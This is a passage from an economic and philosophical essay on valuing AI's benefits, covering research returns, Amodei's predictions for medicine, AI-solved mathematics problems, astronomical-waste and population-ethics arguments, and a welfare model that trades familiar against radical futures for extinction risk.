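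From 1988 to 2022, American output per hour grew by about 1.9 per cent a year. About half of this came from *capital deepening*, or giving each worker more buildings and machines. Another 0.8 points came from *total factor productivity*, the growth that extra capital and labour don't explain. Government statisticians credit private firms' research and development (R&D) with 0.2 points, and Epoch AI uses an academic estimate to credit public research with about the same. Private and public research together therefore account for about 0.4 of the 1.9 points, or about 20 per cent. Better management, learning on the job and the spread of existing knowledge explain much of the rest.

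An obvious objection is that these figures miss *spillovers*, the benefits that research brings to people other than those who paid for it. Jones and Summers (2022) point out in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* that studies of particular firms and industries largely ignore distant and delayed effects. (This is Benjamin Jones, not the Charles Jones of the utility function.) For example, Einstein's general relativity turned out to be essential for satellite navigation, which made Uber possible, but a study of the taxi industry would not count Uber among the benefits of Einstein's research.

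The 20 per cent also leaves out the investment that new ideas make worthwhile. Without new technology, each extra machine adds less than the last, and growth eventually stops. If capital receives a third of income, standard growth theory implies that 0.4 points of productivity growth eventually produce about 0.6 points of growth in output per hour. Including this investment raises research's share of the total from a fifth to about a third.

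Epoch AI replies that research cannot explain most of the variation in productivity between places and periods, because that variation has too many causes. Even if research explained all productivity growth, 1 per cent more research would raise output by about 0.3 per cent, while 1 per cent more labour would raise it by 0.6 per cent. Epoch AI itself estimates that 1 per cent more research would raise output by about 0.12 per cent.

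But the country spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so the same number of AI agents would be a proportionally much larger addition to research. If agents could do work equal to 1 per cent of the country's labour, they would raise output by 0.6 per cent in ordinary jobs. Using them in laboratories instead would increase the research workforce by a fifth and, even on the lower estimate, raise output by about 2 per cent. That rise would take years and assumes that laboratories also got the equipment they needed. Still, Epoch AI's figures suggest that the first agents would do more good in research, even if automating all work would eventually be worth far more. A society that wanted to protect most jobs could therefore start with laboratories and give up less than the 20 per cent figure implies.

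Epoch AI also argues that AI will automate many ordinary jobs before it can fully automate research, because researchers do much more than reason. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, Epoch AI judged that AI could do only six by abstract reasoning alone. The others include preparing tissue samples and handling toxic materials. This part of the argument still looks sound for medicine.

Epoch AI's doubts about AI speeding up its own development now look less convincing. The essay predicted that a shortage of computing power for experiments would probably prevent a dramatic acceleration. But Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from an investigation by the evaluation organisation METR that AI has probably already helped Anthropic double its pace of progress. A doubling is much less than an intelligence explosion, and it is weak evidence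 about how much AI can speed up laboratories that have to wait for cells to grow.

If Epoch AI is right about the total, most of the possible income gain depends on AI doing ordinary work, where it would also displace the most people. That would put much of the gain outside familiar conditions. It doesn't follow that most of AI's *value* lies there, because output per hour leaves out longer lives, and research could matter much more for health than for income.

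### What a dollar of research returns

Research can explain a small share of growth and still be an excellent investment. Jones and Summers imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then resumes the same projects. It saves a year's research budget, but reaches every later level of income a year late. The benefit of a dollar of research is then:

Benefit per dollar = (g / r) / (x / y)

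Here g is yearly growth in income per person, r is the discount rate and x / y is the share of GDP that the country spends on R&D. With American growth of 1.8 per cent, a 5 per cent discount rate and R&D spending of 2.7 per cent of GDP, each dollar of R&D returns $13.30.

This assumes that research causes all growth and pays off at once. If the benefits take 20 years to arrive, the return falls to $4.90. If new ideas are useful only once firms build them into new equipment, the cost of that equipment lowers the return to between $4 and $5.30. Jones and Summers give about $5 as a conservative estimate, or $10 to $20 after allowing for health benefits and for new products that official inflation figures undervalue. If research causes only a fifth of growth, as Epoch AI estimates, the original $13.30 becomes about $2.70, which would still be a good return.

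Multiplying America's research budget by 13.3 gives 36 per cent of a year's GDP, which is the present value of one year's ordinary growth. Adding this amount to an income forecast would be a mistake because the baseline already includes that growth.

Health benefits can also be counted twice. Jones and Summers suggest either adding the value of longer lives to the benefits or removing medical research from the costs. If medical research is 20 per cent of the budget, removing it raises the return on the remaining research to $16.70. An estimate that values cures separately should use the second method, because the first would count the same lives again.

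These are average returns, but AI would add to the research people already do. Jones and Summers expect the return on extra research to be almost as high, partly because nobody can predict which projects will succeed. The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving adapted their method to estimate the return on extra spending. It concluded that some ways of speeding up innovation are worth funding, but remained sceptical that faster innovation should be society's main priority. Neither estimate covers a tenfold increase in research, which might use up the best ideas or run short of equipment.

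### Amodei's compressed century

The best-known projection of faster science is Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It predicts that powerful AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. In that time, medicine could prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, reduce cancer cases and deaths by 95 per cent or more, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness. For poorer countries, Amodei describes a "dream scenario" of 20 per cent annual economic growth.

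These promises overlap. Half of the 20 per cent would come from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology, including medicine. Malaria treatments would let more people work, and the growth figure already includes that gain. It doesn't include the lives the treatments would save, so only those should be added.

Amodei names five limits on how fast this could happen: the speed of the physical world, missing data, systems too complex to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. Particle physicists, for example, have many theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. AI could eventually get around some of these limits, perhaps by finding cell experiments that replace tests on animals. But some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and researchers have to repeat experiments, so Amodei doubts that anyone could fit a century of progress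 into one year.

A compressed century might raise incomes less than one would expect. Suppose all research, not just biology, made 50 years of progress in ten. At the baseline pace, research would have made ten years of progress in that time, so the gain is 40 years. If research adds 0.4 points a year to growth, as Epoch AI estimates, people would be 17 per cent richer than on the baseline. If research drives all 1.8 points of annual growth, they would be about twice as rich. Both figures are new calculations. Economists already expect a gain the size of the lower figure to be compatible with a society of wage earners.

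It is too early to judge the medical predictions, because their five to ten years begin only when powerful AI exists, which Amodei thought could be as early as 2026. AI now meets part of his definition, since it can prove unsolved theorems. But no AI-discovered drug has full American approval yet, and people disagree about which drugs count as AI-discovered. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the company that discovered the leading candidate used physics simulations as well as machine learning. AI Progress Tracker's *Machines of Loving Grace Tracker* (2026) estimated that the world was 18 per cent of the way to the essay's predictions at the end of November, with 20 per cent for cancer and 5 per cent for economic growth. These scores are the judgements of an unsigned website, but the low figure for growth agrees with the economic data.

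In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) still expects that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he now wants companies to improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. In the original essay, he also predicted that the present economic system would eventually stop making sense, though people might stay useful for some time after powerful AI arrives. If he is right about the order of these changes, many cures could arrive while most people still live on wages.

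### What happened in mathematics

Few of the limits on Amodei's list apply to mathematics, because a proof needs no cells, patients or accelerators. In early September 2026, OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and was one of seven problems that each carried a $1 million prize. AI has since also proved the Riemann hypothesis. Universities still employ mathematicians, students still write theses and journals still publish papers. By the tests used to sort benefits, these results look like a gain that needs reform at most.

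Yet many mathematicians thought their field was worse off. Days after the Navier–Stokes result, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration against AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao and colleagues (2026) say that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving famous problems used to be a good measure of progress because it usually required new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed, simplified and taught. When AI produces solutions faster than people can absorb them, the number of solved problems may rise while understanding doesn't. This example of Goodhart's law arose within familiar institutions.

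The Fields medallists' letter drew more than 7,000 signatures within a week, but mathematicians don't agree on what the goal is. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, describes attitudes ranging from seeking understanding in order to solve problems to the reverse. Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but doesn't want to tell the problem-solvers that their attitude is wrong. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the meaning of understanding has always changed. Some human proofs already run to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb.

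The economist Gans (2026), in *The Mathematicians are struggling*, finds the complaint puzzling because the prizes were for solutions, not the search for them. He adds that people can still learn from working on a problem that someone else has solved. Gowers tells a story that partly supports this. At 11, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, beginning with a case that Euler had settled two centuries earlier. He failed but learned a lot about sequences of numbers. However, he didn't know about Euler's proof, and a student who can ask AI for the answer may not try for as long.

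A benefit can leave institutions looking the same and still change what people get from them. Someone who sorts "AI proves theorems" only by whether universities survive will miss this. A better description would include whether people still learn to do mathematics and whether anyone understands the proofs. A limit on outcomes might not help, because understanding can decline without anyone having to live in a radically new way.

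The loss would not show up in income or life-years, at least at first. If weaker training eventually led to fewer useful inventions, later income would be lower, and an estimate should count the damage there. The value of understanding for its own sake needs a separate entry, which could be negative.

Understanding for its own sake has no good price, but spending gives a rough idea of its size. Jones and Summers report that basic research, which is done with no particular use in view, makes up 17 per cent of American R&D. That is about 0.5 per cent of GDP. Even if the country paid for all of it out of curiosity alone, the sum would be small beside the 13 per cent income gain that economists generally expect from AI. This is only a rough guide, because people can value something far above what they pay for it. It seems best to report the value of understanding separately and say who gains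 or loses it.

### The same discoveries in 10 years or 40

Much of the value that people attribute to AI in science is the value of getting discoveries sooner. Amodei says that human scientists are already on course to eliminate most cancer this century, because death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. (At that rate, a 95 per cent reduction would take almost 150 years.)

To separate the value of speed from the value of the discoveries themselves, suppose a set of discoveries will be worth 100 when it arrives, whether in 10 years or 40. The table gives the set's value today. The figures are invented, and the discount rate is net of any growth in the discoveries' value.

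| Discount rate | Value today if they arrive in 10 years | Value today if they arrive in 40 years | Share of the 10-year value that comes from speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91 | 67 | 26% |
| 3% | 74 | 31 | 59% |
| 5% | 61 | 14 | 77% |

At a 3 per cent discount rate, more than half of the value of the early discoveries comes from having them 30 years sooner. If everyone over the next thousand years counts equally, the delay loses only 3 per cent of the value, because the early path brings 990 years of benefits and the late path 960. But a person who is 50 now would be 60 when the benefits begin on the early path and 90 on the late one, and might not live that long.

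The reachable share also depends on when, if ever, scientists would make the same discoveries without AI. Suppose the discoveries are worth 100 when made, and that automated laboratories would make them in 10 years and laboratories led by people with AI tools in 25. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, they are worth 74 today by the faster route and 48 by the slower one. If nobody would ever make them without AI, the slower route captures 48 / 74, or about 64 per cent, of the gain from AI. If scientists without AI would make them in 40 years, 31 of the value would exist anyway, so the slower route captures (48 − 31) / (74 − 31), or about 39 per cent, of the gain.

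If laboratories led by people needed the full 40 years even with AI tools, the share would be 41 per cent in the first case and zero in the second. The discoveries are the same in every case, so an estimate has to give three dates for them, one for each route and one for the world without AI.

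## Account for value found only in unfamiliar futures

Almost every gain so far has had a familiar version, even if it was smaller or came later. Doubled income is a smaller version of a 55-fold rise, and ten extra years of life are a smaller version of a thousand. But some of the value that people hope AI will bring has no familiar version. Our descendants might settle other star systems and number in the trillions. Many might be conscious programs, or *digital minds*. They might also have forms of wellbeing that present human brains can't support. On some moral views, these gains are so large that cures and higher incomes hardly matter by comparison, while on others these gains add little value.

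### How large the numbers get

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, made the classic estimate of what is at stake. He considers the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, which has roughly 10^13 stars. With advanced technology, the energy of one star might run a computer that performs 10^42 operations a second, and simulating a human brain might take 10^17. The number of minds that could exist at once is then:

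10^13 × 10^42 / 10^17 = 10^38

If each simulated person lives for a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster means 10^38 fewer lives, or roughly 10^29 fewer per second. Bostrom also gives a figure for readers who doubt that software can be conscious. If 10 billion biological humans could live around an average star, each second of delay means more than 10 trillion fewer lives.

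Bostrom concludes from this that reducing risk matters more than hurrying. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could cause or prevent would last for years or decades. For someone who wants to maximise total wellbeing, a one-percentage-point cut in the risk that humanity never settles the stars would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. Bostrom used the phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from delay, but later writers have often used it for the loss if expansion fails or goes wrong, as the online reference entry *Astronomical waste* explains.

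A temporary limit on outcomes would lose far less value than a permanent one. If settlement could last a billion years, keeping to familiar conditions for the first thirty would lose 0.000003 per cent of its value, while keeping to them for ever would lose nearly all of it. Bostrom counts anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, and a permanent limit would fit that description.

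Waiting to settle space loses little value only if the stars are still available afterwards. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in "No Easy Eutopia" that the first wave of settlement could capture essentially all the resources anyone will ever have, and that AI might make this possible within decades. If one country kept to familiar conditions while another sent out probes, the country that waited might find nothing left to settle.

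### Measuring a future with a gamble

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to compare futures as different as these. They give extinction a value of 0 and the *best feasible future* a value of 1. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A future is worth 0.5 if it is as good as a 50–50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction, and 0.1 if it is as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth more than 0.5 and a *eutopia* if it is worth at least 0.9.

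Their main test case is the common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all are wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and choose among many cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little.

Most of the common-sense utopia would be easy to recognise as good, but it isn't quite a familiar future. It has about twelve times as many people as today's world, and some of them may live in space. The familiar package would bring higher incomes and better health to a population close to today's size, so the common-sense utopia is a generous upper limit on what familiar conditions could offer.

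### How a happy world could miss most of the value

Moorhouse and MacAskill think even the common-sense utopia could have flaws that deprive it of most of its possible value. The most obvious is that it may be too small. They suggest that a flourishing galaxy could be worth billions of times as much as a future confined to our solar system. Nobody in the smaller future would feel the loss, because the missing people would never have existed.

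Whether it is a loss depends on population ethics, the study of how to compare populations of different sizes. On the *total view*, a population's value is the sum of everyone's wellbeing, so a huge population with fairly good lives can be better than a small one with excellent lives. On a *critical-level view*, a life adds value only if its wellbeing is above some positive threshold, and a life below it subtracts value even if the person is glad to be alive. A future full of happy but very short-lived digital beings could be excellent on the total view and worse than nothing on a critical-level view.

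Digital minds create a further problem, because neither owning them nor giving them the vote is safe on every reasonable view. If people own them as they now own software, an enormous number of conscious beings might have much worse lives than they could have had. But if digital minds can vote, their copies could soon outnumber human voters, and someone who thinks human values are especially important might then regard almost everything of value as lost. Moorhouse and MacAskill list many other possible mistakes. For example, a free and prosperous society might ban the most valuable experiences available to it, much as most countries now ban most recreational drugs.

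They suggest that one mistake could be so costly because the value of the future may be a product of several factors:

Value = factor 1 × factor 2 × … × factor n

Each factor, such as happiness, freedom or diversity, gets a score from 0 to 1, and the scores are multiplied together. A future that scores 0.7 on five factors is worth 0.7^5, or about 0.17. Perfecting one of the five raises the value only to 0.24, whereas raising all five to 0.9 gives 0.59. A future with four perfect scores and one score of 0.1 is worth 0.1. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this last future to a person who has money, friends and a good career but suffers from severe depression.

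They also consider the case where each of five scores is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future is then worth about 0.03, while the best one in a thousand are worth at least about 0.48. So an average future would have about a fifteenth of the value of an exceptionally good one, even though its scores average 0.5.

The model's result depends mostly on multiplying the factors. Five scores of 0.7 multiply to about 0.17, but their average is 0.7. The model also treats the scores as independent, but a society that thought carefully about digital minds would probably think carefully about population and freedom too. That would make very good futures more common than the model implies. And because no score is below zero, the model leaves out futures worse than extinction.

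The reachable share depends most on whether size is one of the factors. If it is, a limit on population and settlement keeps the score for size near zero, and improving the other scores can't make up for it. Otherwise, a familiar society could in principle score well on every factor.

### Easygoing and fussy views

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *easygoing* if a wide range of futures count as nearly as good as the best, and *fussy* if only a narrow range do. Whether a view is easygoing depends largely on whether it is *bounded*, meaning there is a limit to how good a world can be, or *unbounded*, meaning there is no such limit.

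The total view is unbounded and extremely fussy. People could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve only one 20-billionth of the possible value. Filling all the galaxies wouldn't be enough either, because some ways of using matter and energy might produce far more wellbeing than others. As a hint of this, Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they doubt he meant it literally. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds built differently from ours might have a much wider range of intensity.

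Moorhouse and MacAskill consider several versions of bounded views, which put a ceiling on value. They argue that the ceiling makes only a narrow kind of bounded view easygoing, by allowing a fairly small civilisation to get close to the maximum.

The ceiling could apply to the value of the entire universe. But the universe may be vast or infinite and contain many other civilisations, so humanity's contribution would be a tiny part of the total. Since any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, doubling our contribution would then roughly double the value we added, as on the total view.

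Alternatively, the ceiling could apply only to the difference humanity makes. Suppose good things can add only so much value, bad things can subtract only the same amount, and a single happy or miserable solar system gets halfway to the relevant limit. A civilisation spread across 10^22 stars would then lose half its value if conditions around just one of them were terrible. On this view, a civilisation doesn't have to be large to achieve most of the possible value, but it does have to eliminate almost everything bad.

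The last version subtracts the bad from the good before applying the ceiling. This view is easygoing but has an odd consequence. If a million galaxies of misery were exactly balanced by some larger number of happy galaxies, the whole would be worth no more than extinction, yet adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would make it a mostly great future.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that easygoing views are probably wrong. But the total view has consequences that many people will find at least as odd. On the total view, a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. So their conclusion depends partly on which odd result a reader finds easier to accept, and preferring the last bounded view isn't an obvious mistake.

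MacAskill has since developed a different bounded view in *The Saturation View* (2026), published by Forethought, the research organisation behind *Better Futures*. On this view, the value of an experience depends on how good it is and how many similar experiences already exist. MacAskill compares the range of possible experiences to a colour wheel lit by tiny lamps. The first experience of a kind lights a dark area, and each near-copy adds less brightness. In a simplified version with nine colours, a world of endless copies of one excellent life can never reach a value of 6, while a varied world can approach 9.

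This view has a ceiling, but it doesn't help the common-sense utopia much. MacAskill thinks that getting close to the ceiling would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. Suppose there are 10^24 forms, and each person in the common-sense utopia has a million experiences unlike anyone else's. One generation would cover a ten-millionth of the wheel, and ten thousand generations would cover a thousandth. (This is a new calculation, and it is generous because it assumes that one experience is enough to light each form fully.)

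### The share on different views

The next table shows how much these moral views can change the reachable share. The baseline is a world of 10 billion people with lives as good as today's. To isolate the effect of population size, the common-sense utopia has 100 billion people with lives of the same quality. The best future has 20 billion galaxies, each worth a billion common-sense utopias. The last column shows a package closer to familiar conditions, in which 10 billion people have lives a fifth better than in the baseline. The figures are new calculations from these simplified assumptions.

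| How value grows with total wellbeing | Share captured by the common-sense utopia | Share captured by better lives for 10 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion (the total view) | 1 part in 22 billion billion | 1 part in 1,000 billion billion |
| As a logarithm | 4.9% | 0.4% |
| Levels off, with half the maximum at 25 billion people | 72% | 5.4% |

The second row uses the same formula as income does when gamma is 1, ln k / ln K. The common-sense utopia has ten times the baseline's wellbeing and the best future has 2 × 10^20 times as much, so the share is ln 10 / ln (2 × 10^20). A logarithm has no upper bound, but it rises so slowly that a modest future still has a noticeable share of an enormous one's value.

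In the third row, a future with N billion people has a value of N / (N + 25). The common-sense utopia is therefore worth 100 / 125, or 0.8, the figure Moorhouse and MacAskill use to illustrate bounded views. Their scale starts at extinction, but the reachable share is measured from a world without AI. That baseline is already worth 10 / 35, or 0.29, so the reachable share is (0.8 − 0.29) / (1 − 0.29), or 72 per cent.

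Even when value levels off, as in the last column, better lives for 10 billion people capture only 5 per cent, because most of the common-sense utopia's advantage in this example comes from its extra 90 billion people. A ceiling on value therefore doesn't guarantee a high reachable share for the familiar package. That share also depends on how soon value levels off and whether familiar conditions allow a much larger population.

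If only the quality of each life matters, and not the number of lives, the extra people add nothing, and the shares depend on income, health and how much better a life could become. Jones's ceiling on an individual's utility may not apply here because, as Bostrom points out, future technology might greatly expand people's mental capacities, and nobody knows whether the benefits would level off.

The table also assumes that people would never reach the stars without AI. If they would get there a few centuries later, nearly all of this value is already in the baseline. A permanent limit that also bound later generations would then leave the world worse off than it would have been without AI, and the reachable share would be negative.

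Ordinary discounting changes the estimate even more. At 3 per cent a year, a benefit in 1,000 years counts for about one seven-trillionth of its size. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, and a benefit delayed that long would be divided by a number with more than 1,200 digits. Bostrom says his conclusion could hold under some discounting of future goods, but it can't hold under a constant 3 per cent. An estimate that discounts cures at this rate but doesn't discount the value of distant galaxies mixes two incompatible methods.

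### Reasons to count this value for less

Many people would reject the gambles that give these futures their value. If the common-sense utopia is worth less than 0.6, a 60 per cent chance of the best future and a 40 per cent chance of extinction is better than the common-sense utopia for certain. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this isn't intuitive, but reply that calling a gamble better doesn't oblige anyone to take it, since it might be wrong to risk other people's lives without their consent.

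That reply separates what is valuable from what people are permitted to do, but it doesn't justify the low number. By Moorhouse and MacAskill's definition, anyone who sincerely judges the guaranteed utopia to be better than the 60 per cent gamble has given it a value above 0.6. They therefore need to show that such judgements are unreliable, and they have some evidence. In studies of charitable giving, people often respond weakly to the number of lives at stake. People also tend to expect that one more improvement would make life almost perfect, then want further improvements once they have it. If people who reached the common-sense utopia reacted the same way, they might see how much more was possible.

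However, people might not want the alternatives even if they understood them. Cold Takes' *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* reports a survey in which several hundred people rated descriptions of utopias, chosen or written to be as appealing as possible. None averaged as high as 4 out of 5. The descriptions may have been poor, or people may be unable to judge a life so different from their own. Either way, the survey gives little reason to treat the value of a very unfamiliar future as known.

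More fundamentally, "the best future" may have no definite value. The method requires that any two futures can be compared, which Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* calls "a very substantive assumption" in a footnote to the web edition. Someone might think that a galaxy of blissful digital minds is neither better nor worse than a planet of human families, nor equally good. On that view, the reachable share has no single value.

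Infinite worlds are a problem even for the total view. If the universe already contains an infinite amount of wellbeing, adding a happy galaxy doesn't change the total. If it also contains infinite suffering, the total is undefined. One response is to count only the difference that humanity makes. Another is to adopt the Saturation View, which gives every world a finite value, but readers of Forethought's newsletter raised serious objections to it. One asked why value should have an upper limit when a logarithm would also give diminishing returns. Another objected that the value of helping people here would depend on what was happening in distant galaxies. MacAskill answered the second objection by saying that each experience affects the value only of very similar ones, so in practice distant lives would rarely change the value of helping people here.

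A small share can also make the world it describes sound worse than it is. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant that many futures far below the best would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". A hundred billion people who are free, healthy and happy don't become less so because a larger civilisation was possible. On the total view, leaving other galaxies unsettled is still an immense loss. But on a *person-affecting* view, where only effects on people who exist or will exist anyway matter, no one suffers that loss. Bostrom's 2026 paper on superintelligence considers only people now alive, and for them the main loss from a limit would be years of life.

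Finally, someone deciding whether to lift the limit should compare the common-sense utopia with the future an unrestricted civilisation can be expected to reach, rather than with the best future. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that the best future is a narrow target, so an unrestricted civilisation could easily miss it. MacAskill comes close to expecting that, if humanity survives, the future will be less than a tenth as good as the best feasible one. On a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1, if the common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 and the unrestricted future is worth 0.1 on average, the limit protects far more value than it gives up. On the total view, though, even a tenth of the best future is worth vastly more than any common-sense utopia, so allowing for failure hardly changes the result.

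### Report it on a separate line

If an analyst is unsure which moral view is right and averages them, the result depends on how the views are put on a common scale. Suppose the better lives for 10 billion people are worth 1 unit. On the total view, the best future is then worth about 10^21 units. Even if the analyst gives the total view only a one in a billion chance of being correct, the best future adds about a trillion units to the average, and the estimates for income, cancer and ageing have almost no effect on it.

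Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate a method that gives nearly the opposite result. They consider one unbounded view and two bounded ones, each with a one in three chance of being right, and set the value of the best future at 1 on all three. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 (a stand-in for some tiny number) on the unbounded view and 0.8 on the bounded ones, so its average value is about 0.53. It seems to capture more than half of the best future's value because the method assumes that the same amount is at stake on every view.

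Moorhouse and MacAskill don't recommend this method. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the influence of the unbounded view on ordinary choices to less than a billionth of what it was, which seems absurd. Moorhouse and MacAskill favour methods that treat more as being at stake on the unbounded view, but they don't reach a firm conclusion.

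They also compare a cautious option with an ambitious one. The cautious option has a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia and a 5 per cent chance each of eutopia and extinction. The ambitious option has a 70 per cent chance of eutopia, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of a dystopia. With these probabilities held fixed, setting the best future at 1 on every view strongly favours the cautious option, largely because the worst future is 10,000 times as bad as the best is good on one of the bounded views. A method based on how widely each view's values vary makes the options nearly equal. A third method, which compares the views in pairs, strongly favours the ambitious option.

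Analysts should report the value of vast populations, digital minds, space settlement and unknown forms of wellbeing on a separate line from income and health. They should include the moral view and discount rate used, whether the limit to familiar conditions is temporary or permanent, and values for both the best future and the one people should realistically expect. Readers who are confident in the total view can then give this line priority over everything else, while those who reject it can still use the estimates for people with recognisably human lives.

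## Calculate the opportunity cost and test the assumptions

When vast futures are counted separately, the main remaining gains are higher incomes and longer lives. Jones's equation for lifetime welfare combines the two. The estimate below uses it with gamma at 2, a ceiling of 7 and a net discount rate (the yearly discount rate minus the birth rate) of 1 per cent. The calculation is new and illustrates the method. No published study has used these packages.

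### One estimate from start to finish

The baseline is Jones's world without AI, in which consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. In the familiar package, growth is 3.5 per cent, the rate economists forecast for 2050 if AI advances rapidly. Mortality falls to 0.9 per cent, which raises life expectancy in the model from 100 to 111, close to the ten extra years achievable through reform alone. The radical package uses Jones's 10 per cent growth rate and halves baseline mortality to 0.5 per cent, which raises life expectancy to 200.

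Since some people would call much longer lives familiar, the table also includes a familiar package with halved mortality.

| | Baseline | Familiar package | Familiar package with halved mortality | Radical package |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth a year (g) | 2% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 10% |
| Deaths a year (m) | 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Welfare if everyone were at the ceiling: 7 / (0.01 + m) | 350 | 368.4 | 466.7 | 466.7 |
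| Loss from being below the ceiling: 1 / (0.01 + m + g) | 25 | 18.5 | 20 | 8.7 |
| Total welfare | 325 | 349.9 | 446.7 | 458.0 |

If long lives count as radical, the results are:

Reachable share = (349.9 − 325) / (458.0 − 325) = 24.9 / 133.0 = 19 per cent

Opportunity cost = 458.0 − 349.9 = 108.1

If long lives count as familiar, the share is 121.7 / 133.0, or 92 per cent, and the opportunity cost is 11.3 units. A year of life at today's average income is worth 6 units. For each person alive at the start, the opportunity cost is therefore equivalent to just under two such years if long lives count as familiar, and 18 if they count as radical.

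The share is low in the first calculation because most of the radical gain comes from longer lives. Halving mortality alone would add 113 units to the baseline, while 10 per cent growth alone would add 17. The familiar package captures 41 per cent of the gain from growth but only 16 per cent of the gain from lower mortality.

These totals assume that each package arrives immediately and lasts forever. In practice, growth would rise over decades and a new treatment would take years to reach everyone, so the totals are more useful for comparing packages than for predicting anyone's future.

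### The opportunity cost as a risk of extinction

A cost of 108 units means little to anyone who has to choose a policy. Jones's method turns it into something easier to judge, the largest extra one-time risk of extinction that would be worth accepting to get the radical package instead of the familiar one:

Largest acceptable risk = 1 − (welfare with the familiar package / welfare with the radical package)

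The opportunity cost is 1 − 349.9 / 458.0, or about 24 per cent, if long lives count as radical, and 2.5 per cent if they count as familiar. A permanent limit on outcomes is worthwhile when lifting it would add more risk than the applicable percentage.

Suppose a government thinks that unrestricted AI would add a 10 per cent risk of extinction. The limit then does more harm than good if only the radical package can halve mortality, but it is well worth having if the familiar package can too. Growiec and Prettner report in *The Economics of p(doom)* that the philosopher Toby Ord attributes about 10 percentage points of extinction risk this century to AI, while the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus implies about 3. Both figures lie between the two cutoffs, where the decision depends on which package can halve mortality. But they are estimates of AI's total risk, and the decision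 also depends on how much of that risk the limit would remove.

The cutoffs assume that failure means extinction. If failure only returned the world to the baseline, the limit would be worthwhile when the risk was above 81 per cent if long lives count as radical, or above 8.5 per cent if they count as familiar.

A one-time risk can also be compared with the monthly limits that some people propose for AI companies. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the example of a cap of 1 per cent existential risk per company per month. One company at that cap would reach the 24 per cent total in about 27 months and the 2.5 per cent total in two and a half months. Three companies at the cap would reach those totals in nine months and in less than one month.

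### Gains lost for good and gains delayed

Suppose people live with the familiar package for ten years, and then society lifts the limit and they get the radical one. The ten years are worth 56.0 units and everything afterwards is worth 380.8, for a total of 436.9. The wait therefore reduces the total by 21 units instead of 108. The next table gives the results for other waits, with long lives counted as radical.

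| Wait for the radical package | Welfare lost | Share of the radical gain kept | Extra extinction risk worth accepting to avoid the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.4 | 98% | 0.5% |
| 10 years | 21.1 | 84% | 4.6% |
| 30 years | 50.6 | 62% | 11% |
| For ever | 108.1 | 19% | 24% |

Incomes mostly catch up after a ten-year wait. They grow by 42 per cent during the wait instead of 172 per cent, but once growth reaches 10 per cent, society is only six and a half years behind where it would have been. The deaths are permanent, and for every 1,000 people alive at the start, about 37 who would otherwise have lived through those ten years would die during the wait.

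Those deaths account for about 17 of the 21 units, mostly because the people who die miss the long lives they would otherwise have had. Slower income growth accounts for only about 4. If long lives are reachable within familiar conditions, people don't have to wait for them. Avoiding a ten-year wait for the rest of the radical package is then worthwhile only if it adds less than 1 per cent to the risk.

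Whether to wait also depends on how much safer AI would become in the meantime. Suppose launching the radical package today carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. In this estimate, waiting ten years is better if the risk at launch falls below 18.5 per cent. Barnett is therefore right in this case, though only narrowly, to reject a ten-year delay that cuts the risk by one point. If today's risk is 5 per cent, the same wait is better only if it brings the risk below 0.5 per cent. The required cut is smaller when the risk is high because people get ten good years before the launch, and those years are worth more to a society that is less likely to survive it.

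In Bostrom's model, the loss from the first year of waiting is equivalent to about 2.4 percentage points of risk instead of half a point, because he assumes that the death rate is higher and that superintelligence almost eliminates it.

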